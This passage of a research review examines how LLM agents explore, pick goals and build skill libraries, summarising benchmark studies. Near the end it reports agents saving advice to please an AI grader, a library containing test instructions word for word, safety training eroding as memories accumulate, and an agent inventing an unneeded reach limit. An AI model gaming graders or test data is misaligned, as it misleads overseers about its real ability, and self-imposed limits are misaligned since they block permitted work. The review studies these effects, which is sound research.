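Grok 4 followed a different pattern in each run, even though Szeider had set its temperature to zero. Small differences early in a run, perhaps including the operator's replies, may have been enough to change which pattern it followed.

Szeider also reports that no agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its limited tools or tried to continue beyond the end of the session. The lack of requests is the most informative of these findings, because the agents could easily have asked the operator. They had no tools for acting outside the system, so the fact that none tried to continue past the session is weaker evidence about what they would do with more access. Nobody told an agent to abandon its project, so the experiment didn't test whether any agent would keep an aim against instructions.

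The results also offer limited support for the idea that these agents originated final aims. The agents consistently started projects, but the projects varied. One GPT-5 agent designed artefacts and another built a system for organising knowledge. A stable preference for starting projects doesn't show that an agent is attached to any one of them. A researcher could test for attachment by offering the o3 agent another interesting topic in the fifth cycle and seeing whether it went back to its ants.

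### Routines that take over when the user leaves

GenericAgent is a general-purpose agent that works on a user's computer. In one overnight session in 2026, its software detected that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes and notified the agent without giving it a specific task. Over about the next fifteen rounds, the agent checked which programs were using the network and found a stock-trading application occupying 939 ports at three in the morning. It wrote three monitoring scripts, summarised news from technology websites, and found two known security flaws in an installed software package. It also corrected inconsistent names in its history files.

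GenericAgent was still following its developers' instructions after the user left, so this work is weaker evidence of initiative than it would be if a person had done it unasked. The developers had given the agent routines for inspecting the computer and improving its own skills, and they say it chose its tasks based on these routines. A preset policy also barred it from making payments, publishing or making destructive changes.

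For exploration without a list of pending tasks, the developers also specified how to weigh one possible task against another:

S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I

Each term is a score on a ten-point scale. B rewards filling gaps in the agent's range of skills, D rewards improving skills it uses often, U is practical value and I is innovation. The software calculates the first two, and the language model estimates the others. The formula for breadth is

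B = 10 × max(0, 1 − n / (m + 1))

where n is the number of skills the agent has in a category and m is the average across categories. If the average is four, an empty category scores 10, a category with two skills scores 6, and one with five or more scores 0. A preference for variety, which Voyager's designers expressed in words, is here a number that anyone can change.

The weights can also change with use. If a task scored above 8 but the user's work involved the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the software cuts by 10% the weight that contributed most to the score. GenericAgent's priorities can therefore move away from the designers' starting values, unlike those in Voyager's fixed prompt, but the designers also wrote the rule that changes them. The designers say they don't yet have enough data to know whether the adjustment works.

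The overnight session is one example, which the developers selected from more than 500 to show what the system can do. They didn't compare it with a session without the routines, so we can't tell from it how the underlying model would have responded to the same message without them.

### Agents that explore poorly when told to explore

An agent can also fail to explore because it is bad at exploring. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents in three text-based environments: a household, a simulated science world and a crafting game. They gave the agents no task except to explore freely and collect as much useful information as possible, with a limit of 100 steps. To score the result, they listed places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should find, and calculated

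coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints

They then gave each agent's notes to a separate agent that had to complete tasks in the same environment. That agent always ran on Qwen3-4B, so any change in its success came from the notes.

| Exploring model | Average coverage | Change in the second agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 points |
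| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

Models given the same request to explore achieved coverage of between 13% and 90%. The weaker models often stopped early or repeated themselves, and their notes made the second agent slightly worse. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks reduced coverage further. In the household, the trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after an average of about 12 of the 100 steps it was allowed.

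Nachkov and colleagues used the same model, Qwen3-4B. Its low coverage suggests that their agent reread the same files partly because the model explores poorly, whatever the prompt asks for. The result for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, shows that not all language models have this weakness. The comparison did not include GPT-4.

Coverage measures how well an agent finds what the researchers consider important. An agent that spent all 100 steps examining one cupboard would score badly, even if the cupboard was what interested it most. Because the prompt asked for exploration, a high score suggests that the agent follows this instruction well, but doesn't show that it would explore without being told to.

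Exploration also improved with training. In one of every six training attempts, Ye and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for finding checkpoints, and in the rest they rewarded it for completing tasks. When given tasks directly, this version succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the version trained only on tasks. When it could explore first, it succeeded 79.5% of the time. Training can therefore build a tendency to explore into a model's weights, so a model whose prompt doesn't mention exploration may still have been trained to explore.

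### Useful surprises that agents ignore

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested a narrower kind of curiosity. They gave agents ordinary computer tasks and placed a complete solution where the agents were likely to find it, for example in a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. They then counted how often each agent saw the solution and how often it opened, ran or requested it.

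| Set of tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used or examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks such as email) | over 90% | 6% or less |

The ranges cover three models, and the most extreme result came from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld. It encountered documentation explaining that a command would return the full solution in 97.5% of runs, but used the command in only 0.5%.

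Suspicion of a trap doesn't seem to explain why the agents didn't use the solution. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning in runs where they had seen the solution but not used it, and it found no case of an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion. The agents generally didn't mention the solution at all. They were capable of understanding it, since they used it much more successfully when the researchers put it directly in the prompt.

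These results complicate the idea that an agent simply does what it is told. The planted solution was the easiest way to complete the assigned task, so an agent focused only on that task should have used it. The agents seem to have followed a familiar routine for tasks of that type and overlooked what didn't fit it.

Several changes made agents more likely to examine the planted solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b examined it in 11% of runs with little reasoning and in 37% with a lot. Agents also paid more attention to the solution when they had only a basic command line and no dedicated editing tool. The most effective prompt required them to investigate every file they found before continuing, and it also gave the best results on the original Terminal-Bench tasks, which contained no planted solutions. But even with the best combination of settings, agents ignored the solution in most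 runs. Three attempts to increase the behaviour by training a model also failed.

Every agent had an assigned task, so the experiment measures whether agents notice useful surprises during a task, not how they choose goals. Voyager prompts GPT-4 for the next task in a separate request, where GPT-4 may be more likely to notice an unusual item than it would be while writing code.

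## What a growing skill library does to behaviour over long runs

Voyager's skill library is empty when a run begins and gains a program each time the critic accepts one. By the hundredth iteration, GPT-4 is writing code with a very different set of examples than it had at the tenth. This could change what the agent can do, what it tends to do, or what it aims at.

A growing skill library can change what an agent is able to do, what it tends to do, or what it aims at. For comparison, a person who learns to drive can reach new places. She may also stop walking to the shops, and she may come to love driving so much that she goes out with no destination and gives up other pleasures for it. Any of these changes can happen without the others, and each takes different evidence. Most experiments on skill libraries measure only success rates, which are enough to measure ability. To measure a tendency,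 a researcher needs a record of what the agent chose when it could have chosen something else. To identify an aim, the researcher also has to find out what the agent will give up for it.

### How earlier tasks influence later ones

Two of Voyager's requests to GPT-4 matter most here. In simplified notation:

next task = P(instruction, situation, record)

new program = W(task, situation, retrieved skills)

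P is GPT-4 prompted to propose a task, and W is GPT-4 prompted to write code. The record consists of the lists of completed and failed tasks.

The library appears only in the second line. If an experimenter swapped the library between two tasks and left the bot and the record unchanged, the next request for a task would be the same, and GPT-4 would propose much the same task. The swap could make a difference only once GPT-4 started writing the program.

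A small difference in stored code can change which activities the agent pursues later. Suppose two copies of the agent, with the same model and the same instruction, both get the task "Craft 1 fishing rod". One retrieves a sound program for making sticks, and the other retrieves one with a hidden bug. The first crafts the rod, so GPT-4 can go on to propose catching and cooking cod. The second fails four times, and the software lists the task as too hard. GPT-4 may then avoid fishing for the rest of the run. This influence of early events on much later behaviour is called path dependence.

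The agent's task record and possessions can have the same kind of effect without any library. One unlucky failure goes on the list of failed tasks whether or not the agent stores programs, and an agent that finds iron early has different options from one that doesn't. So a change in Voyager's behaviour over a long run is not necessarily caused by the library.

A long list of completed tasks should steer GPT-4 away from what the agent has already done, because the prompt asks for novelty, but retrieved programs encourage it to use familiar methods for the new tasks. Two of the programs that Wang and colleagues print, one for filling a bucket and one for catching fish, search for water in the direction (1, 0, 1), which is south-east in Minecraft. GPT-4 may have copied this from a stored program or from the instructions for the helper functions. Either way, a default like this could repeatedly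 send the bot the same way and so affect which landscapes it reaches, even though nobody intended it to.

### Three runs that diverged

The 30 kinds of item found in all three of Voyager's main runs include a full set of iron armour, an iron pickaxe, a furnace and common kinds of stone. Most of these are on the tech tree or close to it. The runs differed much more in the other items they found.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
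|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of item collected | 63 | 58 | 67 |
| Kinds found in no other run | 17 | 12 | 23 |
| Examples of these | Cactus, scaffolding, ender pearl | Amethyst, spyglass, lily pad | Redstone, clock, diamond sword |
| Types of terrain crossed | 8 | 5 | 12 |

No type of terrain appears in all three of Voyager's runs. Voyager, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT all visited snowy taiga, a cold spruce forest, in the second trial, but none of them did in the first or third. The four agents probably started each trial in the same place, and that place probably changed between trials. Much of the difference between Voyager's runs may therefore come from where it started rather than from what it learned.

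The landscape can't easily explain all the differences between the runs. Runs 1 and 2 made a bucket, which takes three iron ingots. Run 3 didn't, although it crossed a river and an ocean and made a full set of iron armour, which takes 24 ingots. All three runs had sticks and string, the ingredients of a fishing rod, but only runs 1 and 2 made one. Run 1 never made a torch, although it had coal and sticks.

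These differences are consistent with path dependence but don't establish it. The item lists leave out failed tasks, so they don't show whether the third agent tried and failed to make a fishing rod or GPT-4 never proposed one. The small amount of randomness in the task proposals could also have produced the differences.

To test properly whether an early event changes later behaviour, researchers could start many runs from the same saved world and make one early change to half of them, such as adding a failed fishing task to the record or an extra program to the library. If, after 160 iterations, runs from different groups differed more than runs from the same group, the early change would be the cause.

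### Larger libraries that agents use less

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed skill libraries over longer sequences of tasks, though not in Minecraft. It arranged 500 tasks into five sequences of 100, covering law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. Easier tasks came first, and tasks that required similar skills were close together. After each task the agent received feedback and could write a new skill or revise an old one. The skills were documents with written instructions and sometimes code.

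GPT-4o, the weaker of the two models compared, wrote 384 skills, or about three for every four tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, wrote 205, or about two for every five tasks, and used them more often. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of GPT-4o's skills at 5.68 on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's at 7.94. Part of this gap may be due to formatting, because a skill with an invalid format scored zero whatever it contained.

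The printed examples show how the skills differ in content. One of GPT-4o's skills filters trading data by date, which a model could easily rewrite in a few lines of code. A skill from GPT-5.3-Codex explains how to check that a figure taken from a financial table has the right year, unit and line item, which is useful for a class of questions.

On tasks where the agent produced valid answers both with accumulated experience and when starting afresh, the experience still raised average scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o gained more on average than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so an overgrown library did not cancel the benefit.

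But most of the benefit may have come from keeping context and feedback rather than from the library. Guan and colleagues also let GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 keep their context and feedback between tasks in three subjects without writing any skills. The average score was 0.469 when the agents started each task afresh, 0.585 with context and feedback alone, and 0.582 when they also kept a library.

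With the library, the agents did better on questions with one exact answer in five of six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On open-ended questions, they did worse in five of six, although some of the differences were tiny. Guan and colleagues suggest that stored skills may make an agent rely too heavily on its earlier solutions. If so, the library changed how the agents tended to answer as well as how much they could do.

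A growing library can also make the right skill harder to find. In ContinualSkillBench, the agent receives an index of its skills with each task, so every new skill makes the index longer. Voyager avoids this by including only five stored programs in a prompt, but a larger library has more programs that could displace the right one. Suppose each unrelated program has a 2% chance of ranking above the right one. In a library of 50 programs, about one would rank higher, so GPT-4 would usually still receive the right program. In a library of 500, about ten would rank higher, so GPT-4 usually wouldn't receive it.

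### The contents of the library

In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated what a library contains from the model that uses it. Their agents write robot-control programs and carry skills and notes from one task to the next. The hardest simulated tasks, called RoboLab, involve moving objects in cluttered scenes. By the end of RoboLab, each library written by Claude Opus 5 held 306 to 322 skills, but a typical final program used only five. Still, some skills were widely useful, such as one for gripping the rim of a bowl, which appears in 66 later programs.

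OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on RoboLab with its own library than with none. The researchers then gave it libraries written by two other models.

| Library available to GPT-5.6 Sol | Success on RoboLab |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Its own | 42.4% |
| Written by Kimi K3 | 55.7% |
| Written by Claude Opus 5 | 60.6% |

With the same model, tasks and time limit, the library's effect went from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 13.7 because of what it contained, not because the agent had more time to learn. Each figure comes from three runs over 105 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects and had few checks on whether the robot had gripped anything. When a distance or threshold from an earlier task failed in a new scene, the agent often kept adjusting it instead of looking for another approach. Kimi K3's library had more general routines for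 gripping. Using one of them, Kimi K3 passed all ten tests of a task that involved picking up a banana, after failing all ten without the library.

Across all the simulated tasks, a skill library helped most when a model succeeded sometimes but not reliably. It added an average of 12 points where success without it was between 30% and 80%. It added only 3 points below that range, where models saved few useful skills, and about 1 point above it, where they had little room to improve. GPT-4 may also have had little room to improve when Voyager took its old skills into a new world, since it completed 11 of 12 attempts without them.

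### Repairing skills

If faulty skills can do harm, an agent needs a way to correct them. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 166 office and data tasks in 20 families. The eight or nine tasks in a family share an underlying workflow, such as extracting figures from documents and reconciling them. The agent starts each family without skills. After every task, it receives feedback and can add, rewrite or delete skills.

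Of the eleven models tested, six completed more tasks this way, four completed fewer and one showed no change.

| Model | Tasks completed without skills | Tasks completed with skills | Skills per family | Tasks in which the agent used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 71.1% | 1.05 | 46% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.3% | 34.9% | 2.50 | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.4% | 56.0% | 1.50 | 67% |
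| Qwen-Coder-Next | 45.2% | 44.6% | 5.45 | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 52.4% | 46.4% | 1.10 | 85% |

The results for Kimi K2.5 and Qwen-Coder-Next each changed by only one task, which is no evidence of an effect. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 14 tasks and GPT-5.3 Codex lost 10. Their libraries were almost the same size, but GPT-5.3 Codex used its skills far more often. Its library in ContinualSkillBench was also small and often used, yet its scores rose there. A small library that the agent uses often can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether its skills are correct.

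Zhao and colleagues found that most models could write skills, but the better models were better at repairing them. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected skills after specific failures, such as mishandling stored values in spreadsheets, and used the corrected versions later. When a model didn't recognise a mistake, it often repeated it across the whole family of tasks. Qwen's models tended to add a new skill after nearly every task instead of improving an existing one.

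Zhao and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the full history of its earlier work instead of a library. It completed 51% of tasks, fewer than with no history. This seems to conflict with ContinualSkillBench, where context and feedback alone worked as well as skills, but Zhao and colleagues put the whole history in front of each task, and the models and tasks were different. The comparison suggests at least that a long history isn't always useful.

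Voyager has no separate step for repairing or deleting stored programs. Wang and colleagues label one printed example "smeltFiveRawIronV2", which suggests that GPT-4 sometimes wrote a second version of a skill. But it would normally do so only when a similar task came up again, and the curriculum discourages repeated tasks. A faulty program can therefore stay in the library for a long time while new programs call it.

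### Skills that go out of date

A correct skill can also stop working because its surroundings change. Wang, Li and colleagues took programs that Claude Opus 5 had written for household tasks and ran them, unchanged, on robots with simulated faults. The programs succeeded 94% of the time under the original conditions and 90% under faults that left the main camera in place, but only 9% when that camera had moved. The programs located objects using the camera's old position without checking whether it was still correct.

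Programs written without a library had the same weakness, so accumulating skills didn't cause it. But a library can spread such an assumption to every later program that calls a skill containing it.

Agents can also keep applying lessons that don't generalise. Wang, Li and colleagues examined 116 physical-robot attempts that failed or only partly succeeded. In 87, the program had stopped at a limit or followed a rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single mishap in practice. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 decided that an arm could reach no further than 0.49 metres, although it could reach 0.56 metres with the gripper tilted. Two test scenes required a longer reach than the agent's limit allowed. Here, experience had made the agent too cautious, which changed what it tended to do as well as what it could do.

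Voyager's list of failed tasks could have a similar effect. If "Craft 1 copper pickaxe" were on the list when a game update added copper tools, the prompt would still describe the task as too hard.

Deleting old material is only a partial remedy. An agent can delete the skills it uses least, as DreamProver does with its lemmas, but in open-ended exploration a rarely used program may be the only one that can handle lava. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend retesting rules that came from a single incident. Voyager's software could occasionally remove old entries from its list of failed tasks so that GPT-4 might propose them again.

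### When accumulated experience does harm

An agent can raise its scores by learning things its designers didn't want it to learn. In ContinualSkillBench, one of GPT-5.3-Codex's skills includes advice to match the style that "the prompt/judge" expects. A skill written by Claude Opus 4.7 includes a warning that a language model may be grading the answer, and advice to cover several topics the grader might look for. Some of this is ordinary attention to what a client wants, but the agents also saved knowledge about the grading, which would be of little use elsewhere.

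SEAR set out to test whether agents could prepare for household tasks without seeing the instructions, but a library that Claude Opus 5 had built earlier contained one of those instructions word for word. A later version of the library matched 37 of the 200 instructions, so the researchers could not use it. The agent had saved notes from its work and need not have intended to cheat.

Accumulated errors can also make an agent stop trying. In one SEAR run, the unreliable success check also controlled when the agent stopped, so 637 attempts ended without another try at gripping the object, and later sessions inherited the check.

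*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports more serious harm. Agents' safety training became less effective as they accumulated memories, and the agents introduced security weaknesses when they made and reused tools. These problems affected agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The finding about tools applies fairly directly to Voyager, which also reuses programs after a limited check, although a bad program in Minecraft does little damage. The finding about memories applies less well, because Voyager records only the names of tasks and whether they succeeded, with no descriptions of past conduct for GPT-4 to imitate, and its tasks give GPT-4 little reason to refuse anything. Libraries that agents share or download may also contain malicious code.

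All of these cases can arise without the agent acquiring a new goal. An agent that imitates its own past mistakes or writes to satisfy the grader may still be trying to do what it was told.

### Changing the instruction or the library

A thought experiment can separate the effects of the library from those of the instruction. Suppose one copy of Voyager has spent a long run exploring and filled its library with programs for mining and crafting, while another has spent the same time fighting monsters. An experimenter puts each library into two new agents, one told to discover diverse things and the other told to defeat as many monsters as possible. All four start in the same new world with an empty inventory and an empty record, and the experimenter adapts the criteria that demand novelty.

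| | Told to explore | Told to fight monsters |
|---|---|---|
| Explorer's library | The original combination | Same library, new instruction |
| Fighter's library | Same instruction, new library | The fighter's original combination |

If the instruction sets the aim, both agents in the left-hand column should explore and both in the right-hand column should fight, though their success may differ. The right-hand agent with the explorer's library might be slower at first, or it might have better armour because it can already make iron tools. In either case, the library would have affected its ability.

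If the explorer's library also creates a tendency, the agent with that library should go on more mining trips than the other agent given the same instruction, including trips that don't help it fight. In Voyager, this tendency could only develop gradually, because the library doesn't affect the first proposal. But if mining tasks succeed more often, the record will fill up with them, and GPT-4 may propose harder mining tasks. The tendency should then weaken as the agent collects programs for fighting.

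Showing that the agent had a new aim would require stronger evidence. The agent would have to keep exploring even when this clearly reduced the number of monsters it defeated, and continue after the prompt ruled it out. The experimenter would also have to repeat the test with an empty library. If the agent still explored, the behaviour would come from GPT-4 rather than from anything the agent had accumulated. If it stopped, the library would be responsible, but the test wouldn't show whether the agent valued exploring or was just copying old programs.

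Researchers have tried parts of this experiment with assigned tasks. In the new-world test, Voyager kept the skill library it had built while exploring and made whatever the researchers asked for, such as a compass. This is a weak form of the case in the top right of the table. The old library didn't prevent new work, but the agent couldn't choose its own tasks because the researchers had switched off the automatic curriculum.

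SEAR comes a little closer. In one experiment, the agents invented their own practice tasks without any instruction for the eventual task, using libraries from earlier work. They then saw the instruction and could rewrite their programs once. For three of the four models tested, the rewritten programs did better on average than the general programs from practice in each of 21 sequences. The agents evidently applied what they had practised to the new task. However, the general programs also received the instruction when they ran, so the improvement reflects how well the agents could use the instruction, not whether they preferred their earlier pursuits.

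SEAR also has a counterpart to the bottom left of the table. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.6 Sol's library but kept its tasks the same, its success rate rose by 18 points. The researchers had again assigned the tasks, so this was a change in ability. These experiments don't show what would happen if an agent could choose its own tasks after either swap.

The form of the skills could affect whether a library influences which tasks an agent chooses. Voyager's skills are JavaScript programs, which play no direct part in that choice. The agents in ContinualSkillBench and SkillFlow store written instructions. One of Claude Opus 4.7's skills includes a rule, marked as critical, to write the output file before exploring or reading at length, and the agent can reread this rule on later tasks. A skill document could just as easily contain a rule about which tasks to prefer. That rule would be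 a standing instruction written by the agent, and it could survive a change in the designers' prompt until somebody deleted it. The printed skills only cover how to do assigned tasks.
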